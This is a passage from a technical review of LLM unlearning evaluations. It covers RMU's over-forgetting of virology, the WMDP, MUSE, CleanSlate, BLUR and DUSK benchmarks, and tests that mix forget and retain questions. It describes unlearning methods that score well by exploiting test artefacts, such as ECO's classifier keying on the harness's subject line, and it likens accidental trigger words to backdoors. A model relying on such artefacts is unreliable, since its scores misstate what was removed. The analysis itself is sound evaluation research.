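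The choice between these retain questions also changes the ranking of methods. Li and colleagues compared RMU with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B. RMU had the best overall MMLU score, at 57.1 against 51.2 for the runner-up, SCRUB. On virology it had the worst, at 25.9, while the other three scored between 37 and 41. Those three also left much more of the target knowledge in place, with WMDP biology scores between 43 and 60, so their higher virology scores don't make them better methods. But a reader who saw the overall MMLU scores and not the virology scores would think RMU was better at both removing the target knowledge and keeping other knowledge, when its greater removal came with a larger loss in virology.

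MMLU's virology questions are not very reliable. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) lists virology among the five subjects with the most faulty questions. Without the faulty questions, one large model rose from 16th place in virology to first. Small differences between methods' virology scores therefore mean little. But the errors can't explain a fall from 52.4% to 25.9%, because the same model answered the same questions both times.

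Li and colleagues published MMLU scores by subject, but later papers often give less detail. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses the WMDP corpora with WikiText as the retain corpus, and reports a single average MMLU accuracy for each model. It finds that its method beats RMU on both WMDP and MMLU. A loss confined to virology would be hard to see in that average, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new method is more precise than RMU.

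### Whether a model should forget virology

A lower virology score after unlearning could reflect over-forgetting, or it could be part of what the developer wanted. WMDP's biology section includes 228 questions on "dual-use virology", meaning knowledge with both medical and military uses, and its forget corpus comes from the papers such questions were based on. A model never trained on those papers would presumably know somewhat less virology. Thaker, Hu and colleagues argue more generally that effective unlearning should lower the retain score when retain questions are correlated with the forget corpus.

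Li and colleagues nevertheless count the loss as damage. They describe the MMLU questions as introductory and write that RMU "unlearns too much". They also chose virology as one of the subjects used to check whether general knowledge survives.

The size of the drop supports their reading. A model retrained without one collection of research papers would still have learned from textbooks, encyclopedias and news reports, so it would be unlikely to end up guessing on introductory questions. After RMU, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B did even worse on MMLU virology than on the WMDP biology questions that RMU was meant to make them fail. Most of the loss is therefore probably over-forgetting, but nobody can say how much, because there is no retrained model to compare with and WMDP does not specify what virology score a model should have after ideal unlearning.

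The same paper shows how a benchmark could be clearer about this. It includes three smaller tests in which the model has to forget one school or university subject and retain a specified neighbouring one. For example, a model that forgets physics should retain mathematics, and one that forgets economics should retain econometrics. Li and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that are easier to separate than virology and bioweapons. For virology, experts would have to decide which questions a safe model should still answer.

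Li and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the retain corpus, because general Wikipedia articles don't indicate which parts of biology RMU should preserve. They recommend that later methods use the biology papers they collected instead. These may not help virology much, because Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude papers on the exam's topics, so the collection may contain plenty of general biology but little about viruses. They also suggest giving approved users, such as virology researchers, access to the original model. That would help the researchers, but a student with an ordinary account would still be affected by the damage.

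### A classifier that learned the exam's wording

Some methods leave the model's knowledge alone and try to recognise hazardous questions as they arrive. One of them, Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), trains a classifier to tell forget questions from retain questions. When the classifier flags a question, ECO distorts the prompt's numerical representation so that the model answers badly. The ECO paper reports state-of-the-art results on WMDP.

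ECO's developers trained the classifier on exam questions instead of the forget corpus. The test harness, the software that presents the questions to the model, puts a standard line before each one, announcing multiple-choice questions and naming the subject. Most of the retain questions came from MMLU subjects with "college" in their names, such as college biology, and no WMDP subject has that word. Thaker, Hu and colleagues found that the classifier used this difference to separate the two groups perfectly. Without the added line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing.

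Real users don't introduce their questions with the name of an exam subject, so the original result is very weak evidence of how ECO would work in practice. The criticism applies to the first version of the ECO paper and doesn't rule out a better classifier. As with the name filter on TOFU, a method could get excellent scores by using a pattern that the benchmark's designers had accidentally left in the questions.

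Thaker, Hu and colleagues then built their own classifier by adding a linear layer to Llama-2-7B. When trained on the WMDP corpora, it did no better than chance on the exam questions, probably because scraped articles look so different from multiple-choice questions. The team therefore trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half.

| | Original model | RMU | Linear classifier |
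|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 |
| MMLU overall | 58.1 | 57.1 | 54.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 49.4 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 |

The scores for the original model and RMU cover all the questions, so the comparison is approximate. The classifier matched RMU on hazardous biology but was clearly weaker on cybersecurity. It kept nearly all of the virology and computer security scores that RMU lost, but did worse than RMU on MMLU overall and on MT-Bench, a conversation test (6.45 against 7.10). Which method preserves more knowledge therefore depends on whether the retain questions cover all of MMLU or only the subjects near the hazard.

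The classifier had an advantage over RMU because it trained on questions from the same exam. Thaker, Hu and colleagues suggest that a company could get similar training data from real users' questions after release, but they report the result with caution. The result shows that a system can fail the WMDP biology questions and still pass MMLU virology. However, different people wrote the two exams, so the classifier may have learned to tell their styles apart rather than to recognise hazards. A set of hazardous and harmless virology questions by the same writers, in the same format, would be a much harder test.

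## Songs, books and news: finding the text to forget

Choosing the text to forget can be hard for copyrighted works as well as for hazardous knowledge, even though a copyright owner can name the work. A request to forget a novel may concern its sentences or the facts of its story, and a method can remove one without the other. A model may also have learned a famous song from many documents besides the official lyrics.

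### Wording and facts

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. Their forget corpus combined 2.1 million tokens (word-pieces) from the books with 1 million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They estimated how a model not trained on the books would continue each passage, partly by replacing distinctive names with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy") and recording what the original model predicted next. They then trained the model to produce these estimated continuations when given the real passages.

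GPT-4 wrote the 300 forget questions, many of them unfinished sentences, from random passages of the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, a familiarity score, which counts answers that give away details of the series, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and the model named a talking cat and a dragon as Harry Potter's two best friends. The retain questions came from seven general tests of reasoning and common sense, on which accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

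None of those retain questions was about anything close to the novels. Eldan and Russinovich warned that their method might also erase knowledge from the Wikipedia article about the books, which they called an unwanted side effect. But their forget corpus included a million tokens of similar material, and they described the few remaining traces of "wikipedia-level knowledge" as leaks, so it is unclear whether an ideal model should still know what an encyclopedia says about Harry Potter.

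In *MUSE* (2024), Lee, Huang and colleagues measured wording and facts separately, using a benchmark with two versions. In Books, the forget corpus is the Harry Potter novels and the retain corpus is pages from a fan-written encyclopedia. News randomly divides BBC articles into a forget corpus and a retain corpus. A method could distinguish the two Books corpora by style alone, since one is narrative and the other is reference text, whereas the News corpora differ only in content.

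To test whether the model could reproduce the wording, they gave it the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one. To test whether it knew the facts, they had GPT-4 write questions about excerpts, with answers that appeared word for word in the excerpt. One question was about what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer was "There's more in the frying pan." The scores below measure shared wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

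| | Wording of the forget corpus | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books: retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Books: Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| News: original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News: retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| News: NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

On Books, a simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method brought the model's wording score close to that of the retrained model. But its score on the forget questions hardly changed from the original model's, with a difference within the margin of error. On News, NPO almost eliminated copying, reducing it well below the retrained model's level, but left most of the facts in the model. A tester who measured only wording would have called both methods successful.

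The right target depends on the request. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that NPO ended exact copying in its experiments, but explains that EU copyright doctrine can also protect characters, plot and world-building. A forget set made only of the original sentences may be too narrow for a claim over those elements. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) proposes an "ideal" forget set that adds paraphrases and logical consequences of the training text. The paper also distinguishes requests to forget a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, from requests to forget one statement, such as Ron's age.

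If the aim is to remove facts, the Harry Potter novels may be a poor forget corpus. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared excerpts from the books with synthetic textbook sentences. Starting from the subject's name, GPT-4o-mini listed subtopics and wrote textbook chapters for readers from elementary school to PhD level. The researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences. They ran RMU on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it with four-option multiple-choice questions about the series.

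| Forget corpus | Harry Potter exam | Average relative change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.6% | |
| Excerpts from the novels | 36.8% | −33.9% |
| Synthetic textbook | 26.2% | −2.4% |

Training on the textbook brought the exam score close to chance with little general damage, whereas training on the excerpts removed less knowledge and did far more damage. Eldan and Russinovich had already described a likely reason: a model can predict most words in a novel by knowing English, without knowing the story, so training against such text damages its general language ability along with its knowledge of the plot. The size of the gap depends on the method. With representation rerouting, another method, the exam scores were 31.6% for the excerpts and 25.5% for the textbook.

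### Forget questions with answers in the retained text

The facts in a novel also appear in reference works about it. In MUSE Books, the fan pages a model is supposed to remember therefore contain some of the facts that the forget questions might ask about. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap and generated new questions that avoid it.

They first used a program to turn MUSE's forget and retain sets into two lists of simple facts, each consisting of two entities and a relation, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School". They deleted every fact on the forget list that also appeared on the retain list. A language model then wrote roughly four questions for each remaining fact.

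| | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget text | 41,123 | 24,763 |
| Of these, also in the retain text | 13,869 (34%) | 7,851 (32%) |
| Facts touched by MUSE's forget questions | 2,922 | 193 |
| Of these, also in the retain text | 2,449 (84%) | 91 (47%) |
| New questions | 111,855 | 69,609 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the 84% and 47% that many of MUSE's forget questions test knowledge that a model should keep. The problem is real, but these are percentages of facts, not questions. A fact counts as "touched" if its two entities match those in a question. MUSE has only 100 forget questions per corpus, so each Books question touches 29 facts on average, far more than it could test. For example, the question about what Aunt Petunia tells her son could touch the fact that she is his mother, which any fan page would mention, although the answer to the question is a line of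 dialogue.

MUSE's own results suggest that the share of forget questions answerable from the fan pages is much lower than 84%. The retrained model, which had learned from the fan pages but not the novels, scored 74.5 on questions about the fan pages and only 28.9 on the forget questions. If the fan pages answered 84% of the forget questions, the model should have scored far higher on them.

Overlap makes unlearning methods look worse than they are, because tests penalize a model for knowing things it was allowed to keep. Jiang and colleagues showed this on News by testing four unlearned models with and without the overlapping questions. Removing those questions lowered average wording scores from 0.24–0.28 to 0.20–0.22. For one version of NPO, the share of questions answered exactly fell from 10.5% to 5.4%. A higher score here means that the model remembers more, so these results contradict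 their statement at one point that overlap leads testers to overestimate how well unlearning works.

The larger set of questions also exposed knowledge that MUSE had missed. Before unlearning, the Books model answered 25 of MUSE's questions exactly, and after NPO with retain training it answered none. On the new questions, exact answers fell from 4,729 to 1,435, so almost a third remained. Some of these may be lucky guesses, and Jiang and colleagues report no retrained model for comparison. On News, they report detecting 142 times as many memorised items as MUSE, because they asked about 700 times as many questions. The model answered 33% of MUSE's questions exactly and only 7% of the new ones.

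Automatic generation introduces errors. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 76% of the extracted News facts and 61% of the Books facts were accurate. The generated answers agreed with the source text 91% of the time for News and 84% for Books. The program also detects an overlap only when both lists word a fact identically, so some overlapping questions probably remain. DUSK, another benchmark, builds shared content into its documents so that testers can control the overlap.

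### From a request to a forget corpus

MUSE supplies the novels or articles to be forgotten, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) still uses it to test the unlearning of copyrighted text. A company that receives an unlearning request has to find the relevant text itself, in training data that may contain trillions of tokens.

Keeping track of who wrote each training record would help find the text to forget. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, built a program that does this, so that a contributor's request produces a list of records to forget. Xue then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions about Chinese Wikipedia pages and ran NPO on the records of three contributors, or on random sets of the same size. On text the model should keep, perplexity (which is higher when a model predicts a text badly) rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 with the contributors'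 records, and to about 7.5 with the random sets.

Unlearning a forget corpus selected by author seems to do less damage than unlearning a random one, even though each contributor had edited pages on scattered, unrelated topics. But for two of the three contributors, the random set also raised perplexity on its own forget corpus more, to 8.2 and 8.3 compared with 7.3. Weaker unlearning of the author-selected corpora may therefore explain some of the difference in damage. Each condition was also run only once.

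Records of authorship are much less useful for a song, because other people quote it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, an answer on a programming forum and a restaurant review about a sandwich. In one collection of training text, exact matches of at least five words covered 94.2% of the song, and matches of at least 25 words covered 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents.

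Five-word matches alone are weak evidence of copying, since a large enough collection contains short phrases from almost any English text. Some of a song's wording may also be older than the song. About 20% of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched sequences of at least seven words in text collected before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Removing every document that shares a song's wording would therefore remove many documents unrelated to the song.

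Jha and colleagues use the term "curator" for a procedure that turns a request into a forget corpus. To compare curators, they built CleanSlate, a benchmark of 50 books, mostly from the free library Project Gutenberg, and 4,616 songs from the American charts between 1970 and 2025.

### How CleanSlate measures copying

CleanSlate cuts each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. The model sees the first half of a window, $x$, and the test computes the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half, $z$:

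$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$$

Here $z_t$ is the next token of the real text and $z_{<t}$ is the part of $z$ before it. A window counts as extractable if $p_z\ge 0.001$. If 100 characters make up about 25 tokens, a window just reaches this threshold when the model gives each correct token a probability of about 76%.

Someone who sampled 1,000 continuations of such a window would have a 63% chance of getting the exact text at least once. If unlearning lowered $p_z$ from 0.001 to 0.0009, the window would count as removed, but the chance would still be 59%. A result of "100% removed" means that every window fell below the threshold, but a user who sampled many times could still extract some of them.

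A window can also be extractable when the model has not memorised the song. Two models gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive", a 2025 song by The Weeknd that came out after they were trained. The chorus is so repetitive that a model can largely predict the second half of a window from the first.

Each request lists 50 works that the model can partly reproduce. One model could reproduce only 38, so its request lists those. All other works should stay extractable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the requested works had 599 extractable windows and the others had 11,130. A model that stops reciting a book should still be able to answer questions about it, so Jha and colleagues also wrote 12,088 questions about the contents of the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. Six standard tests measure general ability.

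### Searching for the text, or being given it

Jha and colleagues tried a keyword search (BM25), which ranked passages by the words they shared with the requested work, and an exact-match search (Infini-gram), which looked for the longest stretches of identical text. They compared these with a curator that knew the test and used all windows of the requested works as the forget corpus. No real company would have the test windows in advance, but the comparison shows what happens when finding the text is no longer a problem.

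The averages below are for six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all unlearned with SimNPO. The last two columns are changes in percentage points.

| Curator | Requested windows removed | Other works' windows removed | Questions about the works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search in pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Keyword search in late-training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
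| Exact-match search in late-training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Given the test windows | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

All three searches removed a larger share of the windows that should have stayed than of the requested ones. The share of requested windows removed ranged from about 40% or more for the two largest models to under 3% for OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Having the right training data to search was not enough, since OLMo-3-7B barely changed even though the searches used parts of the data prepared for the OLMo 3 models.

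With the test windows as the forget corpus, unlearning removed nearly all the requested windows and most of the others. Llama-3.1-8B lost all 599 requested windows and all 11,130 others, or almost 19 unrequested windows for each requested one.

Jha and colleagues think this happens because works share so much of their wording. The retain corpus may matter just as much. Every run used the same 1,646 passages of general Wikipedia text, so nothing in training rewarded the model for still reciting other songs and books. The researchers did not try a retain corpus of other lyrics, which would help separate the two explanations.

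A company worried about lawsuits might welcome a model that recites fewer songs, including songs it wasn't asked to forget. But the model would also recite fewer of the poems, speeches and public-domain books that users may legitimately want quoted. Even if the company doesn't mind, the result shows that the method suppressed recitation in general rather than just recitation of the 50 works in the request.

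### How the forget corpus reorders the methods

Jha and colleagues then applied SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU to three of the models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same forget corpora for each method. The table shows averages for the keyword search in pretraining text and for the test windows.

| Forget corpus | Method | Requested windows removed | Other works' windows removed | General ability |
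|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Test windows | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test windows | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |
| Test windows | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |

SimNPO comes last on the keyword-search corpus, removing a third as much as RMU, but ties for first on the test windows, where RMU comes last. A researcher would therefore conclude that SimNPO can hardly suppress songs if they used only the keyword-search corpus, and that it does so perfectly if they used only the test windows.

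The results for individual models make this reversal less tidy.

| Requested windows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, SimNPO | 28.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Keyword search, RMU | 97.0% | −0.2% | 1.6% |
| Test windows, SimNPO | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Test windows, RMU | 98.8% | 79.0% | 24.5% |

RMU's lead over SimNPO on the keyword-search corpus comes entirely from Llama, which RMU badly damaged. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 51% to 2%, and its score on hard reasoning tasks fell from 65% to zero. Both methods had almost no effect on the other two models. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that RMU works better than SimNPO when the forget corpus comes from a search.

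The change in SimNPO's own results is much better supported, because it appears on all three models. Depending on the forget corpus, SimNPO either matches UNDIAL or falls nearly 90 points behind it.

UNDIAL's results also show how much the choice of retain questions matters. With the test windows, it removed every requested window, but the model also lost 84% of what it could recite from other works. Only the windows from those works reveal this loss. By the other measures, the unlearning looks nearly ideal, since general ability was unchanged on average and accuracy on questions about the requested works fell by only 2.6 points. SimNPO removed about as much from the other works but did more damage on other tests. On Llama, with the same windows, the hard-reasoning score fell by 37.6 points with SimNPO and by 0.4 with UNDIAL.

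The forget corpora differed in size as well as content. For Llama, the keyword search produced 2,901 windows and the curator with the test windows produced 8,513. For the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, the numbers were 2,737 and 67,323. Each method made a fixed number of passes over its corpus, so a larger corpus meant more updates to the model. SimNPO made one pass while UNDIAL and RMU made two, which put SimNPO at a disadvantage on small corpora.

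The size of the forget set explains some of the results but probably not most of them. When Jha and colleagues doubled the request to 100 works, unlearning with the windows found by keyword search in late-training text removed 38.8% of Llama's requested windows instead of 16.7%, which suggests that more updates helped. But with 50 works, that search had found more than twice as many windows for Llama as the search in pretraining text, and unlearning with them had removed less. For Qwen, there were only 1.6 times as many test windows as windows from the late-training search, yet SimNPO removed 100% with the test windows and 2.3% with the others. Pal and colleagues found that a small part of a forget corpus can be enough, a result they also obtained on MUSE, which is another reason to doubt that size alone is decisive. A comparison with equal numbers of windows and updates would show whether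 the differences remain when size is held constant.

Jha and colleagues also list only one configuration for each method, and they suspect that RMU stalled on Qwen because it is sensitive to its settings. They set the strength of RMU's random direction to 2, while Zhu and colleagues tried 5, 50 and 500 and reported the average of their three best configurations. Xue used 300 in a different setup, and the model hardly forgot anything there either. RMU's low scores on CleanSlate could therefore reflect poor settings as much as the method or the forget corpus.

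## Questions and documents that mix forget and retain content

In CleanSlate, every window of text belongs either to a requested work or to some other work. Most unlearning tests divide their questions the same way. One list is only about the target, the other has little or nothing to do with it, and no question combines the target with other content. Lizzo and Heck warn that such disjoint forget and retain sets make unlearning look more successful than it is.

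Thaker, Hu and colleagues argue that disjoint forget and retain sets reward a method that only checks whether a prompt is about the target, refuses if it is, and otherwise lets the original model answer. The name filter on TOFU did this with a text search, and a method that changes the weights can do much the same while leaving the knowledge in place.

Suppose a tester has 100 forget questions and 100 retain questions. The model gets a point for each forget question it fails to answer and each retain question it answers correctly. A sorter that blocks every forget question and passes every retain question to the original model earns all 200 points. The tester then combines the questions into 100 prompts, each with one question from each list. If the sorter can only accept or reject a whole prompt, its score falls to 100, because rejecting a prompt loses the point for the retain question and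 accepting it loses the point for the forget question. A model retrained without the forget data would still earn nearly all 200 points, since it can answer the retain questions but not the forget questions.

### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker, Hu and colleagues ran this test on TOFU. One prompt asked for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, whom the model should have forgotten, and the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953, whom it should still know. A retrained model gave no name and made up a genre for the first author, but named the second correctly. A model with refusal training refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions, let the whole prompt through, and the model named both authors.

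They then scored the answers to retain questions asked either alone or together with a forget question. Refusal training and ECO did well on the retain questions alone but much worse on the pairs, mostly because they refused the entire prompt. Gradient ascent scored about the same either way, but lower than the other two methods on the retain questions alone.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to four benchmarks in a test called BLUR. For Harry Potter, they joined each question about the series to one about another work of fiction, so a prompt might ask what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called. For WMDP, they turned exam questions into open questions and added questions from seven college subjects. For RWKU, they had GPT-4o suggest subjects unrelated to any of the 200 famous people, because they considered RWKU's retain questions too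 close to the targets. For the TOFU pairs, they followed Thaker, Hu and colleagues.

The score is the share of words in the original model's answer to the retain question alone that reappear, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. The table shows the score for the retain question alone and then for the same kind of question with a forget question in front. SCRUB is an older method that trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain corpus and diverge from them on the forget corpus.

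| | Gradient ascent | NPO | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.311 → 0.142 | 0.302 → 0.151 | 0.256 → 0.104 |
| WMDP | 0.234 → 0.056 | 0.188 → 0.057 | 0.334 → 0.104 |
| RWKU | 0.249 → 0.092 | 0.191 → 0.053 | 0.333 → 0.109 |
| TOFU | 0.323 → 0.308 | 0.523 → 0.299 | 0.484 → 0.277 |

Eleven of the twelve scores fell by more than 40%. The exception is gradient ascent on TOFU, which Thaker, Hu and colleagues had also found to be stable. But in BLUR, that model's score had little room to fall, because its answers were largely garbled even on retain questions alone, with a perplexity of 163 compared with 1.1 for the original model. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain corpus made gradient ascent less stable (its score fell from 0.586 to 0.384), but it still did better on the pairs than plain gradient ascent, so a small drop is not in itself a good sign.

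### How much of the drop comes from the forget question

The forget question may not account for the whole drop. Hu, Kale and colleagues give no score for the original model on the joined questions, and that model would not score 1 either if it worded its answer differently when given two questions.

One of their examples suggests that asking an unrelated question first can change the original model's answer to the second. When asked only about Euler's theorem, the model gave a result about powers of an integer and a prime number. When a question about norovirus came first, it began a statement about the prime factors of a number, which shared few words with the first answer. The printed answers also break off mid-sentence. If the replies had a length limit, answering the first question would have left less room for the second.

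The perplexity reported for the original model is inconclusive. On WMDP, the original model's perplexity rose from 1.38 to 2.12 when the questions were joined. On RWKU, three of the five unlearned models had lower perplexity on the joined questions than on the retain questions alone.

*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) includes the missing comparison, a prompt with two retain questions, in its tests on TOFU. The results differed by type of method.

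After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods, the model answered a retain question worse when it was paired with a forget question than when it was paired with another retain question. Its score on the retain question fell to about its score on a forget question asked alone. The forget question itself therefore lowers the score, and at least part of the drop that BLUR found for these methods is probably real. The result also casts doubt on the stability of gradient ascent. Thaker, Hu and colleagues had run it for one pass over the forget corpus, whereas Jeung, Yoon and No combined it with training on the retain corpus and ran it for five or ten passes.

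Models with refusal training had trouble with any second question. They did worse on the second of two retain questions than on a forget question asked alone, probably because each of their training prompts contained only one question. Some of the loss that Thaker, Hu and colleagues found for refusal training may therefore have been unrelated to the forgotten author.

The order of the questions also mattered a great deal. Most of these models answered whichever question came first, forget or retain, and refused the other, so they were responding more to a question's position than to its content. A tester who always put the retain question first would have seen what looked like perfect unlearning and missed this.

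Jeung, Yoon and No therefore average over both orders. Their separability score is

$$\max(R-F,\;0)$$

where $R$ is the average score on the retain questions in mixed prompts and $F$ is the average score on the forget questions. A method that answers everything or refuses everything gets about zero. One method, which pushes the model towards random guessing on the forget corpus, scored 0.72 for retained knowledge and 0.97 for forgetting on TOFU's 1% split when each question came alone. Its separability was 0.04.

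They also added mixed prompts to the training data, with a refusal as the target for the forget question and the true answer as the target for the retain question. On the 1% split, this raised separability to 0.55, compared with 0.28 for the best existing method. The training prompts contained two questions each, but the models still distinguished forget from retain questions in prompts with up to eight, so they had learned more than the format of the test. The gain shrank as the forget set grew, and separability was only 0.26 on the 10% split. On the 5% split, the new method's ROUGE score on single retain questions was 0.08, compared with 0.75 for the best existing refusal method.

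### Questions that cannot be split

Joined questions are a rather easy form of mixing, because a developer could handle them with a program that splits each prompt into its separate questions and sorts those. Hu, Kale and colleagues give an example that no such program could handle: "Is Botox (botulinum toxin) an appropriate treatment for migraines?" Botox is an ordinary medicine, but botulinum toxin is also a potential biological weapon. The researchers think it is unclear how a good unlearned model should reply.

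One test used 50 questions, written with GPT-4o, that each compared something in Harry Potter with something in *The Lord of the Rings*. For example, one question asks how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. Five models that had unlearned Harry Potter answered the questions. Another language model gave each answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how little it revealed about Harry Potter and one for how much it got right about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers got a 5 for forgetting Harry Potter, but more than 80% got less than 3 for *The Lord of the Rings*. The gradient ascent model only repeated the question about the ring and the wand, and got a 5 for forgetting and a 1 for *The Lord of the Rings*.

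Like the results for joined questions, these lack a baseline, because Hu, Kale and colleagues did not rate the original model's answers. That model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, claimed in its reply to the same question that the One Ring is "not a physical object". A model that weak might have got low ratings for *The Lord of the Rings* even before unlearning. The questions are a good idea, but the ratings can't show how much knowledge the methods destroyed.

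### A wrong answer taken from the forget corpus

Forget content can be added to multiple-choice questions with a smaller change. In each MMLU question used as a retain question for WMDP, Thaker, Hu and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget corpus. They removed questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because the new option might have been correct.

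The change should make a question slightly easier, since one option is now obviously out of place. A model that knows 44% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options scores 58%. If it can rule out one wrong option each time, it scores 63%. The original model generally did improve on the changed questions. After RMU, the change lowered the same model's overall accuracy by 28 points, to near chance, and its accuracy on college biology by almost 30. Its accuracy on virology fell less, but RMU had already reduced it to the level of guessing. A version of RMU with adversarial training, meant to make the unlearning harder to undo, did worse than chance in every subject tested.

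Here the original model serves as a control, which the joined questions lacked, so the loss must come from the unlearning. The loss is also hard to defend as a side effect of safety, because the questions covered all of MMLU and the name of a virus was only one of the wrong answers.

BLUR repeats the test with a list of terms from the forget corpus instead of a single one.

| MMLU accuracy after unlearning on WMDP | Ordinary questions | One wrong answer replaced |
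|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.578 | 0.585 |
| NPO | 0.575 | 0.568 |
| SCRUB | 0.596 | 0.602 |
| RMU | 0.610 | 0.497 |

Only RMU's score dropped clearly. Hu, Kale and colleagues suggest that the other methods had made the inserted terms so improbable that the model was even less likely to choose them. If this made the questions easier, a level score could hide a small loss of ability. All five methods gained about four or five points in the TOFU version of the test, whereas the gains on WMDP were at most two. The difference could reflect a small loss on WMDP, but this is unproven because the two versions used different models and inserted terms, and there are no scores for the original models.

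RMU's weakness comes from how it scrambles activations on the forget corpus. The model may learn to do this in response to single words, and the same words can then disrupt its answer to a harmless question. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare this to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants a trigger word in the training data that later makes the model misbehave, though in unlearning the developer plants the triggers by accident.

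They model the effect of a trigger word as random noise with variance $\eta$ in the model's activations. To a first approximation, the resulting change in the model's output is

$$\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,\;\eta\,J^{\top}J\big)$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations. Their remedy is to add a little noise to the activations on the retain corpus during unlearning, so that the model learns to give the right output despite the disturbance. They report that this makes models considerably more robust without weakening the forgetting. They also argue that NPO and similar methods plant triggers in the same way, which fits BLUR's joined questions better than its swapped answers.

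The size of the loss depends heavily on what the tester inserts and where. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same MMLU questions in several settings. The paper introduces a method, also called RA², that moves activations on the forget corpus towards nearby activations from the retain corpus rather than in a random direction.

| MMLU accuracy | RMU | RMU with adversarial training | RA² |
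|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 56.4 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Forget content inserted into the question | 51.5 | 46.5 | 55.7 |
| Hazard-related cue before the question | 50.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| WMDP example before the question | 29.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 |

RMU with adversarial training scores highest on ordinary questions, by one point, but lowest in every other row, 9 to 18 points behind RA². If a paper reported only ordinary MMLU scores, it would look like the best method, even though it does worst on harmless questions close to the target.

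Inserted content lowered RMU's score by 28 points in the test by Thaker, Hu and colleagues, by 11 in BLUR and by 5 here. The three teams used different terms and test set-ups, so none of these drops should be read as a general figure for RMU. A very frequent term such as "SARS-CoV-2" may be a stronger trigger than one picked at random from a long list.

Ling and colleagues also built a control for the cue test. They put either a harmless cue or a hazard-related one before the same question and measure how far the unlearned model's scores for the four options shift from the original model's. If the hazard-related cue causes the larger shift, the mere presence of a cue can't explain the difference. Even RA² lost almost 14 points on the test that puts a WMDP example before the question, but that test has no matching harmless example, so some of the loss might come from putting any exam question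 first.

### Documents that share facts

Forget and retain content can also mix in a model's training text. A newspaper and Wikipedia may describe the same earthquake in different words. If the newspaper asks a company to remove its article, a model retrained without the article would lose the newspaper's wording but still know about the earthquake. MUSE contains such overlap by accident, and models lose points on its forget questions for knowing some facts they were allowed to keep.

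*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes overlap between the forget and retain sets and tests whether the shared facts remain after unlearning. It covers 120 invented professors, with 20 facts about each, such as birthplace, office number or hobby. GPT-4 turned the facts into profiles in five styles: a career timeline, a magazine feature, an interview, a news report and a list.

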